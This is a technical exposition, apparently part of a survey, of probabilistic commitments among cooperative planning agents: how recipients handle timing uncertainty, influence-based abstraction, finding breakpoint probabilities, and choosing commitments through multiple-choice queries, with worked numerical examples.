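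Each recipient started in a random cell of the ten-cell corridor, with an extra reward of 0 to 10 at the left-hand end. Each provider had a ten-state MDP. In the achievement problems, the provider could open the gate only by entering a state after which it earned nothing, so helping the recipient reduced the provider's own reward. In the maintenance problems, the provider lost reward at every step until it entered a state that shut the gate. The first setting gave the provider three actions with random effects. The other three settings added an action that led directly to the state that opened or shut the gate, with an average probability of about 0, 0.5 or 0.9.

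The gate could now change at any step, according to the provider's best policy for keeping its promise. Zhang and colleagues divided each loss by $v^*_{M^+} - v^*_{M^-}$, so that 100% corresponds to the bound. With four settings and three ways to choose the promise, each strategy has twelve average losses for each kind of commitment. The table gives the lowest and highest of them:

| Strategy | Achievement | Maintenance |
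|---|---|---|
| Shortest enabled time | 0.01% to 0.40% | 0.01% to 22.66% |
| Longest enabled time | 2.69% to 38.08% | 4.80% to 50.00% |
| Constant rate | 0.01% to 52.79% | 0.01% to 9.47% |
| Worst-value timing | 0.01% to 0.40% | 0.45% to 15.02% |
| Minimax-regret timing | 0.66% to 10.15% | 4.45% to 22.99% |

For achievement commitments, the cautious guess did well in every case. In the first setting it lost at most 0.40%, while the optimistic guess lost between 26.5% and 29.3%. A constant rate often did better than the cautious guess, but in one case it lost more than half the range. The recipient can't easily tell beforehand which case it is in, so the cautious guess is the better default.

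For maintenance commitments, no strategy kept its loss below 1% for all three kinds of promise, even within a single setting. The constant rate had the lowest maximum loss, at 9.47%. It never lost more than 0.02% on average with the promises that were best for the recipient, which are usually strong, with a small chance that the gate will shut. With the weaker promises that suited the provider, it lost between 1.80% and 9.47%.

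The results support only part of the objection. Counterexamples at probabilities of 0.1 and 0.3 show that the problem isn't confined to promises with probabilities near 0, and the random tests show losses with promises that the agents might well choose. With the promises that had the highest total value, using the shortest enabled time lost between 0.68% and 4.00% for maintenance, but only between 0.01% and 0.27% for achievement. But these losses are far below 100%. The extreme losses in the corridor depend on a gate that shuts at the wrong moment, and ordinary providers seem to cause this only occasionally. These percentages are averages, however, so a loss of 4% could mean that most recipients lost almost nothing and a few lost a great deal.

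All of these recipients walked along the same kind of corridor. The 2020 paper includes a different problem, in which the provider moves around a ring of four cells. Each time the provider ends a step in a certain cell, the gate has a 0.5 probability of changing if it hasn't already, so its single change can come at any of several steps, even after the promised time. Zhang and colleagues compared the strategies on 12 influences. Again, the shortest enabled time was among the best for achievement, and no single way of guessing from one promised probability was reliably best for maintenance. The recipient's losses on maintenance fell sharply only when the provider also told it the probabilities for two earlier steps.

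## How much detail a commitment should carry

A provider can reduce the recipient's guesswork by adding more times and probabilities to its commitment, or by promising its whole influence, with a probability for every step. Each addition also limits what the provider may do later. Zhang, Durfee and Singh (2021), in *Efficient Querying for Cooperative Probabilistic Commitments*, note that a single time and probability keeps communication short and the agents' problems simple. It also leaves the provider free to respond to what it learns, but makes the recipient less certain.

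Several promises are no harder to write down than one. If the provider promises probability $p_i$ at time $T_i$, for $i = 1, \dots, n$, its linear program has one commitment line for each:

$$\sum_{s \in \Phi_{T_i}} \sum_a x(s,a) \ge p_i \quad \text{for } i = 1, \dots, n$$

Adding a line to a commitment, like increasing $p$, never raises the provider's best value. A provider that replans must apply the rule for $p_t$ to every promised time still ahead, so its new plan has to match several of the old plan's probabilities at once.

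### One more probability for the door

The provider promises that the locked door will be open by step 2 with probability 0.9, and keeps this promise with a policy that always tries to open the door at step 1. The door is therefore open by step 1 with probability 0.8, but the recipient cannot know this.

Suppose the recipient is a courier who must decide in advance whether to come at step 1 or step 2 and can't wait. A delivery is worth 10 at step 1, 8 at step 2 and nothing if the door is shut. If she cautiously assumes the door won't open before step 2, she comes then and expects 0.9 × 8 = 7.2. If she knew the door had a 0.8 chance of being open at step 1, she would come then and expect 0.8 × 10 = 8. The provider could also promise her "0.8 by step 1" without losing anything, because its best policy already achieves that.

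The same addition can reduce the provider's reward if its circumstances change. Suppose the provider has promised only "0.8 by step 2" and learns at the start that working at step 1 gives a reward of 6 instead of 2. It can work at step 1 and try the door at step 2, which gives it the 6 and still opens the door with probability 0.8. If it had also promised "0.8 by step 1", it would have to try the door first and would get only the reward of 4 from working at step 2.

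The pair's expected total depends on the promise and on the pay:

| Promise | Step-one work pays 2 | Step-one work pays 6 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.8 by step 2 | 4 + 6.4 = 10.4 | 6 + 6.4 = 12.4 |
| 0.8 by step 1 and by step 2 | 4 + 8 = 12 | 4 + 8 = 12 |

When the agents must agree before they know the pay, the shorter promise is better only if the probability of the higher pay is above 80%. If a late delivery were worth 9 instead of 8, the courier would gain less from coming early, and the threshold would fall to 40%.

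The provider could also forecast the 0.8 at step 1 without promising it. If the pay then turns out to be 6, the provider works first, the courier arrives at a shut door, and the pair earn only 6. A forecast is the best choice if the provider can warn the courier before she sets off, because the pair then earn 12 or 12.4. Otherwise the second promise is safer.

### Intermediate probabilities for maintenance

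A promise to maintain a condition until a given step also sets a minimum probability that the condition holds at each earlier step. If a gate can shut only once and the provider promises that it will stay open until step 6 with probability 0.7, the probability that it is open at any earlier step is also at least 0.7. The recipient still doesn't know where between 0.7 and 1 each of those probabilities lies. Zhang and colleagues (2023) found that the recipient's losses generally grow with the sum of this uncertainty over the steps before the promised time.

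Here the range is 0.3 wide at each of five steps, a total of 1.5. If the provider also promises 0.95 at step 3, and delivers exactly what it promises, the range narrows to 0.05 at steps 1 and 2, to zero at step 3, and to 0.25 at steps 4 and 5, a total of 0.6.

Zhang and colleagues therefore suggest including intermediate probabilities in maintenance commitments. They leave two tasks to future work. The first is to determine how many steps the provider must specify, and which ones, to keep the recipient's loss below a chosen limit. The second is to estimate how much the provider loses by binding itself to those steps.

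The choice of step can matter more than the number of steps. In the ten-cell corridor of the previous section, the recipient starts in cell 3 and needs the gate to be open at step 2, when it is in cell 1 and ready to go through. A near-zero promise until step 4 could lead it into a loss of 7. If the provider adds a promise of 0.9 for step 2, the recipient can walk left as safely as it could with a promise of 0.9 until step 4. A promise of 0.9 for step 1 wouldn't be enough, because the gate could still shut at step 2. A promise of 0.9 for step 3 would be just as useful to the recipient but would restrict the provider for longer.

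The provider can't identify the right step on its own, because that step depends on the recipient's plan. A recipient whose moves may fail might reach the gate at any of several steps, so it benefits from a longer list.

Extra detail can also help with an achievement promise if the gate may shut again. Zhang and colleagues point out that cautiously assuming the latest possible opening may be a poor choice if the gate will be open only briefly. A recipient that assumes this may conclude that it has too little time to use the gate, when it might do better to prepare for an earlier opening and accept the risk. An extra probability for an earlier step would make that risk easier to judge.

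### When a list of probabilities isn't enough

If a gate changes only once, one probability per step describes the provider's influence completely. Other features need a more detailed description. Suppose a gate closes after every step and the provider has to reopen it. The provider's battery is equally likely to be charged or flat. The provider opens the gate with probability 0.9 at each step if the battery is charged, and never opens it if the battery is flat.

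The recipient sees a shut gate at step 2 and needs to predict whether it will be open at step 3. If the gate was open at step 1, the battery must be charged, and the probability is 0.9. If the gate was also shut at step 1, the battery is almost certainly flat, and the probability is below 0.01. The recipient must therefore remember whether the gate was open at step 1.

Oliehoek, Witwicki and Kaelbling (2019), in *A Sufficient Statistic for Influence in Structured Multiagent Environments*, work out what the recipient has to remember in general. Let $y_t$ be whatever outside the recipient's own model acts directly on it at step $t$, here the provider's attempt to open the gate. Let $d_t$ be a part of the recipient's history that contains everything the history can reveal about $y_t$. They call $d_t$ a d-separating set, after a test from the theory of probabilistic networks that finds which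 variables belong in it. The influence at step $t$ is the conditional probability $I^t(y_t \mid d_t)$, and the recipient uses it to predict the gate:

$$P(u_{t+1} \mid u_t, d_t) = \sum_{y} P(u_{t+1} \mid u_t, y)\, I^t(y \mid d_t)$$

The recipient can now plan in a small model that contains only its own features and $d_t$, a method called influence-based abstraction. Oliehoek and colleagues prove that the best policy in this model is worth exactly as much as the best response the recipient could compute from the whole world, the provider's policy and everything the provider might have observed. They had already presented the result in *Influence-Based Abstraction for Multiagent Systems* (2012), and the later article gives the complete proof and covers effects within a single time step.

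The small model must include every feature that directly affects the recipient's rewards or observations. If the provider controls several features, the recipient also needs their joint probabilities. For example, if the provider tosses a coin to decide which of two doors to open, each door is open with probability 0.5, and exactly one is always open. A recipient that treats the doors as independent would wrongly expect both to be open a quarter of the time and both to be shut a quarter of the time.

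The proof also assumes that the provider's policy is fixed, but a fixed policy can still respond to everything the provider has seen. Oliehoek and colleagues even count a learning algorithm as a policy. A provider that always replans by the same rule therefore has a definite influence, but calculating it would require anticipating everything the provider might learn and every plan it might then make. Providers replan step by step to avoid that calculation. A provider that does so can honestly promise a few probabilities, but it usually can't state its exact influence in advance.

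### How large an exact influence can be

Oliehoek and colleagues compare model sizes in two examples. In the first, a satellite can plan a route for a rover. The rover may be in any of $L$ places, and the satellite's battery has $B$ levels, which the satellite observes. A rover that models the satellite in full must allow for every sequence of actions and observations that the satellite may have had, so at step $t$ its model has

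$$2LB\,(2B)^t$$

states. With influence-based abstraction, the rover needs to remember only whether it has a route and since when, which leaves $L(t+2)$ states. With 20 places and 5 battery levels, the full model has 2 trillion states at step 10 and the small one has 240.

The abstraction keeps the satellite's battery level and history out of the rover's planning problem, but calculating the influence still requires tracking them. In this example, there are $B(2B)^t$ combinations to track, or 50 billion at step 10. The calculation becomes easy if the satellite follows a simple policy. For example, a policy that needs only ten memory states leaves 50 combinations to track at each step.

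The second example is less favourable. Two robots search a house for an object, and each learns at once if the other has found it. Each robot's search affects the other only through that message. But a robot that has heard nothing can infer something about where its partner has been, and the inference depends on where the object is and which rooms it has visited itself. Its d-separating set therefore contains the history of all these features. The table gives the number of states for a house with ten rooms:

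| Model | Step 2 | Step 4 |
|---|---|---|
| Full model | 12.8 million | 82 billion |
| Small model, all histories | 8 million | 320 billion |
| Full model, simplified | 128,000 | 3.1 million |
| Small model, simplified | 640 | 15,360 |

Without simplification, the model meant to be small is larger than the full one by step 4. It becomes useful only if the object never moves, the robots start in known rooms and their moves never fail, because the recipient can then leave out impossible histories. Even then, calculating the influence at step 4 takes on the order of 6.6 million operations, more than the number of states in the simplified full model, so using the small model for a single plan saves little or nothing. It is more worthwhile if the recipient will plan many times against the same influence, for instance because its own task keeps changing.

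### Searching over influences

This compression can also help a planner that chooses policies for the whole team, since many policies may have the same influence. Suppose the provider at the locked door can choose among ten kinds of other work. At step one it has eleven possible actions, and at step two it has eleven if the door is locked and ten if it is open. That gives 11 × 11 × 10 = 1,210 deterministic policies. The recipient is affected only by when the provider tries the door, so these policies have just four different influences.

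For each possible influence, an influence search finds the provider's best policy among those that produce it, and the recipient's best response. The planner then picks the influence with the highest total value. A team that shares one reward always has an optimal deterministic joint policy, so the planner can ignore random policies here, even though the provider needed a coin toss to deliver exactly 0.9.

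Witwicki and Durfee's satellite and rover experiments showed a clear gain when the satellite had only a narrow window in which to act. In 2012, Witwicki, Oliehoek and Kaelbling combined influence search with heuristic search, which discards a group of candidates if even an optimistic estimate of their value is too low. Oliehoek and colleagues credit this work with "orders of improvement" in the computation needed, compared with searches through joint policies. The result applies to restricted classes of problems in which influences are compact. How to search over influences in arbitrary teams was still an open problem when they wrote. The house example suggests why, since a planner gains little from searching over influences that are as complicated as policies.

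### Approximate and learned influences

If the exact influence is too large, the recipient can learn an approximate one from simulations. The bound that Congeduti and colleagues proved (see the previous section) limits how much the recipient loses compared with an exact best response to the provider's policy. It doesn't measure whether that policy is good for the team.

They also give a version of the bound that fits the way neural networks learn:

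$$\text{loss} \le 2h^2 |R| \, \max_{t,\,d} \sqrt{2\, D_{KL}\!\left(I^t(\cdot \mid d)\,\middle\|\,\hat{I}^t(\cdot \mid d)\right)}$$

$D_{KL}$ is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a measure of how far the predicted probabilities $\hat{I}$ are from the true ones. If a door opens with probability 0.8 and the network predicts 0.5, the square root is 0.62. The total error in the earlier bound is 0.6, so the earlier bound is slightly tighter here. The new bound is useful because networks usually learn by minimising cross-entropy, which differs from this divergence only by an amount the network can't change. Training therefore reduces the average of the quantity under the square root. However, the bound depends on the maximum of that quantity, and the average may be low even when the prediction for a rare history is bad.

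A recipient that doesn't know the true probabilities can't calculate either bound. Congeduti and colleagues suggest that it compare its predictions with observed frequencies and allow for sampling error, but this takes a lot of data. If a door opens once within ten steps, the recipient needs only ten probabilities. By their formula, about 4,800 observations for each are enough to be 95% sure that every sampling error is below 0.05. In the ten-step corridor, the bound multiplies errors by 200, so allowing for an error of 0.05 would alone add 10, which is the most the recipient could lose. With long histories, the recipient would need a sample of this size for every history.

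The bounds are therefore more useful as a reason to train predictors in this way than as a guarantee. To see how the predictors do in practice, Congeduti and colleagues trained a recurrent neural network, which keeps a memory of earlier inputs, on simulations in which the recipient acted at random. They then computed the recipient's best policy under the learned influence and tested it in the full simulation. They used three problems:

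- In the first, a rover predicts whether a satellite will send it a route.
- In the second, a traffic light at one of four intersections predicts arriving cars. Some of these are cars that it let through earlier, so its own past actions matter.
- In the third, one of two firefighters predicts what the other will do in a row of three houses.

In all three, the recipient's results improved as the network's prediction error fell. The rover's policy was close to optimal after about six passes through the training data. The researchers conclude that prediction error is a good early sign of how much value the recipient will lose. However, they compared networks at different stages of training, so the correlation partly reflects that training improves both measures. The correlation is weaker evidence that prediction error can identify the better of two fully trained predictors.

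Oliehoek and colleagues describe a 2020 study by He, Suau and Oliehoek in which a planner with a learned influence performed better when it had little time to choose each action. Oliehoek and colleagues also describe methods that do well with even less information. Transfer planning, for example, solves small problems with a few agents and applies the solutions to a large team, ignoring the actual influence of the other agents. In some problems with more than 50 agents, its solutions were essentially optimal.

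A learned influence is only a forecast. If the provider changes its policy after training, the predictions may be wrong, but the provider hasn't broken any promise. To turn a learned prediction into a commitment, the provider would have to adopt some of the predicted probabilities as constraints on its plan.

### Choosing a level of detail

It is worth adding another probability to a commitment if the recipient's expected gain from it exceeds the provider's expected loss of flexibility. When agents consider committing to the full influence, they also have to account for the work of calculating it.

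| What the provider gives the recipient | When it pays |
|---|---|
| One time and probability | The provider expects to learn a lot as it acts, and the recipient gains little from knowing the exact timing |
| A few times and probabilities | The provider is maintaining a condition, or the recipient can name the steps on which its plan depends |
| A probability for every step | The condition changes only once, the provider is unlikely to revise its plan, and the recipient may need the condition at many different steps |
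| Probabilities that depend on history | Past events reveal a lot about the provider, a short summary of them is enough, and the recipient will plan many times |
| A learned forecast | The exact influence is too large, the agents can simulate a stable provider policy, and the recipient can tolerate occasional bad predictions |

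## Choosing a commitment together

Two agents that settle on the simplest form of commitment, with one time $T$ and one probability $p$, still have to choose the two numbers. The recipient generally does better with an early time and a high probability. The provider does better with a late time and a low probability, which leave it freer to do its other work. If the agents share a goal, they should choose the feasible commitment with the highest total value:

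$$\max_{\text{feasible } (T,\,p)} \; v_{\text{pro}}(T,p) + v_{\text{rec}}(T,p)$$

Here $v_{\text{pro}}$ is the expected reward of the provider's best policy that keeps the promise, found by solving the provider's linear program. $v_{\text{rec}}$ is the expected reward of the recipient's best plan under the cautious assumption that the condition becomes true at time $T$ with probability $p$, and otherwise never does.

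The agents can choose from infinitely many probabilities, and each must solve a planning problem to evaluate even one commitment. Neither can calculate a commitment's total value alone, because neither knows the other's model. In their 2021 paper, Zhang and colleagues reduce the choice to a short list of probabilities and let the agents pick from it with one multiple-choice question.

### The shape of the two value functions

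For a fixed time $T$, Zhang and colleagues prove that the provider's value is non-increasing, concave and piecewise linear in $p$. It is concave because the provider can randomise. Suppose it tosses a fair coin at the start to choose between its best policies for promises of 0.2 and 0.6. It then succeeds with probability at least 0.4 and earns the average of the two policies' expected rewards, so its best policy for a promise of 0.4 must be worth at least that much. As the promised probability grows, each equal increase reduces the provider's expected reward by at least as much as the one before.

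The recipient's value is non-decreasing, convex and piecewise linear. Suppose the recipient follows a fixed plan $\pi$, which is worth $v_1^{\pi}$ if the condition becomes true at $T$ and $v_0^{\pi}$ if it never does. The plan's expected value is a straight line in $p$:

$$p\, v_1^{\pi} + (1-p)\, v_0^{\pi}$$

The recipient picks the best plan for each $p$, so its value as a function of $p$ is the maximum of finitely many lines and is therefore convex. The value never falls as $p$ increases, provided the recipient is never worse off when the condition is true.

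In the locked-door example, the provider's value for a promise about step 2 is $6 - 2.5p$ for $p$ up to the breakpoint at 0.8, and $8 - 5p$ from there to the maximum, 0.96. Suppose the recipient is a traveller who must set out before she can see the door. She can take a safe route worth 6 or rely on the door, which is worth $10p$ to her, so her value is the larger of 6 and $10p$.

| Promised probability | Provider's value | Recipient's value | Total |
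|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 6 | 6 | 12 |
| 0.6 | 4.5 | 6 | 10.5 |
| 0.8 | 4 | 8 | 12 |
| 0.9 | 3.5 | 9 | 12.5 |
| 0.96 | 3.2 | 9.6 | 12.8 |

A weak promise is worse than none, because when the promised probability is 0.6 or less, the provider gives up reward and the traveller still takes the safe route. Above 0.6, the traveller gains 10 per unit of probability, which is more than the provider loses, so the best promise is the strongest one the provider can make.

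The best $p$ always lies at one of the provider's breakpoints, counting 0 and the highest feasible probability as breakpoints. Between neighbouring breakpoints the provider's value is a straight line. Adding a straight line to the recipient's convex curve gives another convex curve, whose highest point is at one of the two ends. In the example, the agents only have to compare 0, 0.8 and 0.96. The recipient's curve also bends at 0.6, but its slope increases there, and the total is at its lowest. A search that tried only multiples of 0.1 would return 0.9 and miss the best promise, 0.96.

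The provider can also deliver a breakpoint probability exactly with a deterministic policy. A randomised policy's success probability and reward are averages of those of deterministic policies, so the corners of the provider's curve belong to deterministic policies. The provider needs to randomise only for promises between breakpoints, such as 0.9.

### Finding the breakpoints

Zhang and colleagues find the breakpoints for each time $T$ by binary search:

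1. The provider computes the highest feasible probability and its own value there and at 0.
2. It computes its value at the midpoint of the interval.
3. If this equals the average of the values at the two ends, the curve is straight throughout the interval, because it is concave. The provider leaves the interval alone.
4. Otherwise the interval contains a breakpoint. The provider splits it at the midpoint and tests both halves in the same way.

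At the door, the values at 0 and 0.96 are 6 and 3.2. The value at the midpoint, 0.48, is 4.8 rather than their average of 4.6, so the curve bends somewhere between them. The left half is straight, since the value at 0.24 is 5.4, the average of 6 and 4.8. The bend is in the right half, so the provider splits that half at 0.72 and continues towards 0.8.

However, the procedure never reaches exactly 0.8, because repeated halving gives only fractions of 0.96 whose denominators are powers of two, such as 3/4 and 13/16, and 0.8 is 5/6 of 0.96. The published procedure has no stopping rule for this case, so a provider needs to stop when the interval is small enough. The procedure also records the ends of every interval it tests, including 0.48 and 0.72. These extra points are harmless, but evaluating them takes the agents time.

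The provider can find the answer faster here by using slopes. The line from the left end falls by 2.5 per unit, and the line into the right end falls by 5. They cross at 0.8, where both lines are at 4, and the provider needs only one more calculation to confirm that its value there is 4. Linear-programming solvers usually report these slopes with the solution.

To choose the time as well, the agents compare the breakpoints for every $T$. The courier in the previous section earns 10 for a delivery at step 1 and 8 for a delivery at step 2. The strongest promise for step 2 gives the pair 3.2 + 0.96 × 8 = 10.88. A promise of 0.8 by step 1 gives them 4 + 0.8 × 10 = 12, so they should choose the earlier time even though the door is less likely to be open.

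### Earlier searches

*Commitment-driven distributed joint policy search* (Witwicki and Durfee, 2007) introduced the first search over probabilistic commitments, which was heuristic. As Zhang and colleagues describe it, the search starts from a set of commitments and makes local adjustments to their times and probabilities. Such a search can get stuck in the door example. If it starts with no promise and tries a probability of 0.1, the total drops from 12 to 11.75, so it goes back to 0. It would find 0.96 if it started above 0.6, but that threshold isn't known in advance.

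In *Commitment-based service coordination*, Witwicki and Durfee (2009) organised the search as a dialogue in which agents request services and receive promises with a time and a probability. They report finding approximately optimal policies in a small fraction of the time that an optimal method needed. Witwicki's *Commitment Abstraction for Efficient Planning and Coordination in Stochastic Multi-agent Systems* outlines the procedure, in which agents select a set of commitments, build policies that keep them, estimate the quality for the whole team, and repeat until they find no further improvement. Unlike the breakpoint method, these methods handle many tasks and promises at once, but they don't guarantee the best available result.

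In their 2010 paper on influences, Witwicki and Durfee also split intervals of probability, but they do so to find every probability that some deterministic policy can deliver. These include all the breakpoints, along with many probabilities that a pair of agents would never need, because a mixture of other policies delivers them with more reward for the provider.

### One multiple-choice question

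When the agents don't know each other's models, the provider queries the recipient, since only the provider knows which commitments are feasible. The provider offers $k$ commitments and states the reward it expects under each. The recipient adds its own value for each commitment to the provider's expected reward and returns the commitment with the highest sum, which both agents then adopt.

The labels matter because a recipient that considered only its own reward would always ask for the strongest promise. A traveller who never uses the door would have no preference among the offers and might pick 0.96 by chance. She can see from the labels that picking 0.96 would reduce the provider's reward by 2.8.

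The provider has to choose its offers before it knows what the recipient needs. Zhang and colleagues assume that it has a list of $N$ possible recipient models, with a probability $\mu(j)$ for each. It scores a set of offers $Q$ by the total value that the pair can expect after the recipient has answered, the expected utility of selection (EUS):

$$\text{EUS}(Q) = \sum_{j=1}^{N} \mu(j) \max_{c \in Q} \left[ v_{\text{pro}}(c) + v_{\text{rec}}^{\,j}(c) \right]$$

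Suppose the provider at the door expects one of two equally likely travellers. The first has her own route, worth 6, and no use for the door. The second has no other route, and the door is worth $8p$ to her. The table gives the pair's total for each breakpoint.

| Promise by step 2 | First traveller | Second traveller | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 12 | 6 | 9 |
| 0.8 | 10 | 10.4 | 10.2 |
| 0.96 | 9.2 | 10.88 | 10.04 |

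If the provider decides alone, it promises 0.8, which is not ideal for either traveller, and the pair's expected total is 10.2. If it offers both 0 and 0.96, each traveller picks the promise that is best in her case, and the expected total rises to (12 + 10.88)/2 = 11.44.

The provider can again restrict its offers to breakpoints. The provider can work out which models would lead the recipient to choose each offer. The value curves for those models are convex, so their average is too, and some breakpoint has at least as high an average value as the original offer. Replacing each offer with such a breakpoint can't lower the EUS.

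Even so, with 20 possible times and ten breakpoints for each, the provider could form about 2.5 billion different sets of five offers. A greedy search evaluates only about a thousand of these sets. It starts with the best single offer, then repeatedly adds the offer that raises the EUS most.

At the door, the greedy search picks 0.8 first, because that is the best single promise, and then adds 0. This pair has an EUS of 11.2, slightly below the best pair's 11.44.

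The greedy search can't do much worse than this, because the EUS is submodular, which means that an offer adds less to a large set than to a smaller set within it. Adding 0.96 to a query that contains only 0 raises the EUS by 2.44. Adding it to a query that already contains 0 and 0.8 raises it by only 0.24, since the second traveller would otherwise have chosen 0.8. A classic theorem about submodular functions then guarantees that a greedy set of $k$ offers achieves at least this fraction of the best possible EUS:

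$$1 - \left(\frac{k-1}{k}\right)^k$$

The guaranteed fraction is 0.75 for $k = 2$ and about 0.67 for $k = 5$. In the example, the greedy pair achieves 98%. Because the guarantee is a fraction of total value, it is meaningful only when totals are positive, and many planning problems include penalties that can make them negative. The agents can avoid this problem by always including "no promise" as an extra option and applying the guarantee to their gain over that option.

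The submodularity result comes from research on recommendations. In *Optimal Bayesian Recommendation Sets and Myopically Optimal Choice Query Sets*, Viappiani and Boutilier (2010) studied how to learn a person's preferences by asking her to choose from a set of products. They showed that the most informative set to ask about is also the best set to recommend. A provider can therefore use the same set to learn about the recipient and to offer it something useful. They also gave worst-case guarantees for people who sometimes choose the wrong item, a case that the commitment protocol leaves out.

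### Random problems and a restaurant kitchen

Zhang and colleagues first tested the protocol on 50 random problems. The providers and the corridor recipients were of the same kind as in their random tests of the recipient's guesses, but each provider now considered ten equally likely recipients. The researchers compared the breakpoints with even grids and with the probabilities that deterministic policies can deliver, and counted how many each method had to consider per commitment time:

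| Probabilities considered | Random problems | Kitchen |
|---|---|---|
| Even grid, steps of 0.1 | 7.8 | 6.4 |
| Even grid, steps of 0.05 | 15.1 | 11.8 |
| Even grid, steps of 0.02 | 37.1 | 28.0 |
| Deterministic policies, grouped to within 0.02 | 26.5 | 16.4 |
| Breakpoints | 10.0 | 4.9 |

In the random problems, the breakpoints gave the highest EUS in the least time, and an even grid came close only with steps of 0.02. The shorter computing time matters because the provider has to evaluate every commitment for every possible recipient. With 20 possible times and ten recipients, the breakpoints require solving about 2,000 recipient planning problems, and the finest grid requires about 7,400.

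Greedy queries were nearly as good as the best queries found by exhaustive search. This held with 50 possible recipients and with unequal prior probabilities, so the guarantee of 0.67 to 0.75 appears very pessimistic for problems like these.

The kitchen comes from the video game *Overcooked*. A row of counters divides a 7 × 7 grid between a chef and a waiter. The chef has to chop a tomato and put it on a plate on the counter, and the waiter has to deliver it for a reward between 5 and 15. A pot may also start to boil at any step, with a probability of up to 0.1, and the chef loses 1 for every step until it turns off the heat. The waiter also has to look after a customer, and loses up to 0.1 per step for each cell between them. The chef promises that the chopped tomato will be on the plate by a certain time with a certain probability. Each agent can then plan with a model of its own half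 of the kitchen.

The researchers scaled the results so that 0 is the value without any commitment and 100 is the value a central planner achieves if it sees the whole kitchen at every step. A query with two offers scored 99.6, and one with five scored 99.8. The best commitment a central planner could choose for the two agents scored 99.9, so the agents lost almost nothing by having to ask. A random feasible commitment scored only 14.5, which shows that the choice of time and probability matters a great deal.

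The kitchen is a favourable case, however, because the tomato is the only thing that connects the two agents, and a delivery is worth much more than a few steps of neglecting the pot or the customer. Without a commitment, the chef and the waiter deliver nothing, so almost any delivery counts as a large gain on this scale. The researchers also tried three food items while still allowing only one promise, and the scores hardly changed. This suggests that the agents rarely had time to deliver more than one item, so the test shows little about problems where several promises would be useful.

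On the random problems, the best commitment achieved 90% of the reward that a single planner controlling both agents could get, and a random commitment achieved 82%. These percentages are shares of the whole reward, so they aren't comparable with the kitchen scores. They show that a commitment to a single time and probability can lose a noticeable part of the team's value even when the agents choose both perfectly.

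Some of the loss may come from the recipient's cautious guess about timing, because the agents maximise a predicted total that may differ from the real one. They should do at least as well as they predicted, but they may have passed over a commitment that would actually have been better.

### Honest labels and a common scale

The protocol relies on the provider to label its offers truthfully. The traveller again has a safe route worth 6 and a door worth $10p$. If the provider offers 0 and 0.96 with the correct labels of 6 and 3.2, she chooses 0.96. If it labels the second offer 1 instead of 3.2, she calculates totals of 12 and 10.6 and chooses 0. The provider then gets 6 instead of 3.2, but the pair get 12 instead of 12.8. She can't detect the lie because she doesn't know the provider's model.

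A provider that maximizes the total reward has no reason to lie, but its labels can still cause the same mistake if the agents measure reward on different scales. If the provider counted each unit of its reward twice, its labels would be 12 and 6.4, the sums would be 18 and 16, and the traveller would again choose 0. People who design the agents separately would first have to agree on a common unit.

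An incomplete list of recipient models does less damage, because the recipient evaluates the offers with its own true model and so still picks the best of them. The provider may fail to offer anything suitable, but if it always includes a promise of 0, the agents expect to do no worse than without a commitment.

One round of questions may also be too few when the provider considers many possible recipients. After an answer, the provider can update its probabilities and ask again. Zhang and colleagues tested this with 50 possible recipients and found that the greedy search still produced good queries in the second round. But the search chose each query as if it were the last, and they leave open how a provider should plan its first question when it knows it can ask another. They also assume that the provider knows its own model, so the labels don't account for what the provider may learn later.

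### Agents with different interests

If the agents don't share a goal, the provider no longer has an interest in giving honest labels or keeping its promise. *Optimal Coordinated Planning Amongst Self-Interested Agents with Private State* (2012) addresses the first problem with payments. Each agent reports its private state to a central planner, which chooses the joint action, and the payments make the best joint policy an equilibrium. This restores good coordination but requires the central planner that commitments were meant to avoid. *Learning to Negotiate via Voluntary Commitment* (2025) concerns the second problem, that selfish agents often can't make credible promises even when all would gain from cooperating.

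Conditional promises don't necessarily help agents cooperate. *Enacting Protocols by Commitment Concession* (Yolum and Singh, 2007) describes a merchant who will send goods if the customer pays, and a customer who will pay if the merchant sends the goods. The goods are worth 11 to the customer and 9 to the merchant, and the price is 10, so each would gain 1 from the trade. But each waits for the other to act first, so the trade doesn't happen.

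Yolum and Singh's remedy is for both sides to increase their risk gradually. The customer may first promise to pay once the goods arrive, so it loses nothing if they never do. It may then promise to pay if the merchant commits to deliver, which is riskier because the merchant could commit and then not deliver. Each agent strengthens its promise as the other does, and can stop early with a small loss if the other doesn't respond. Cooperative agents can skip these steps, since either would go first if that raised their total payoff.

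### Several promises, chains and cycles

Cooperative agents may miss a good arrangement if they settle their promises one at a time. Suppose the traveller must pass through two locked doors, each with its own provider like the one above. She gets 20 if both are open and has a safe route worth 6. With no promises, the three agents get 6 + 6 + 6 = 18. If only one provider makes a promise of 0.96, the total falls to 15.2, because she still can't get through. If both do, the total rises to 3.2 + 3.2 + 20 × 0.96² ≈ 24.8. Two separate queries would end with no promises, so the agents need to consider combinations. With ten breakpoints for each provider, there are 100 combinations for two providers and a million for six.

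Negotiation researchers had already encountered the same problem. Zhang, Lesser and Abdallah, in *Efficient Management of Multi-Linked Negotiation Based on a Formalized Model*, study an agent whose agreement on one subject affects its negotiations on others. *Meta-level coordination for solving negotiation chains in semi-cooperative multi-agent systems* (2007) extends this work to linked negotiations spread over several agents and looks for a good order for holding them.

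In a chain of commitments, the agent in the middle is both a recipient and a provider. Suppose the middle agent has already promised a third agent a result with probability 0.5, can deliver it only if the door is open, and has no other use for the door. The best promise from the first provider is then an open door with probability 0.5, which is worth 4.75 to the first provider, compared with 4 at the nearest useful breakpoint of 0.8. The breakpoint rule fails because the middle agent has its own promise to keep, so its value is no longer a convex function of the probability promised to it.

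Witwicki and Durfee solved ten problems with chains of four agents by searching over influences. The exact search took 3,832 seconds on average. When they treated probabilities within 0.1 of each other as the same, the search took 209 seconds and kept 99% of the value. With a tolerance of 0.2, it took 80 seconds but kept only 92%, losing about a third of the improvement over agents that plan separately. The problems lasted only six time steps, so the running times for longer chains could be much worse.

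Witwicki and Durfee point out that a planner can decide agents' influences in order even when they form a cycle, where each agent seems to need the other's promise before it can make its own. In their model, agents affect one another only from one step to the next, so A's influence at step 3 may depend on B's at step 2, which may depend on A's at step 1. The planner can treat these as three separate influences and start with the earliest. This makes a solution possible in principle, but each agent then appears at several levels of the search, and their experiments don't include a cycle.

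In a chain of commitments, the last agent's chance of getting what it needs also depends on the result of the first link, as with Xuan and Lesser's pledge that depends on an earlier task. Choosing better numbers can't remove this difficulty. Witwicki notes that the last agent should change its expectations in response to that result, and proposes a policy over the commitments themselves as future work.

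## What to do when a commitment fails or has to be dropped

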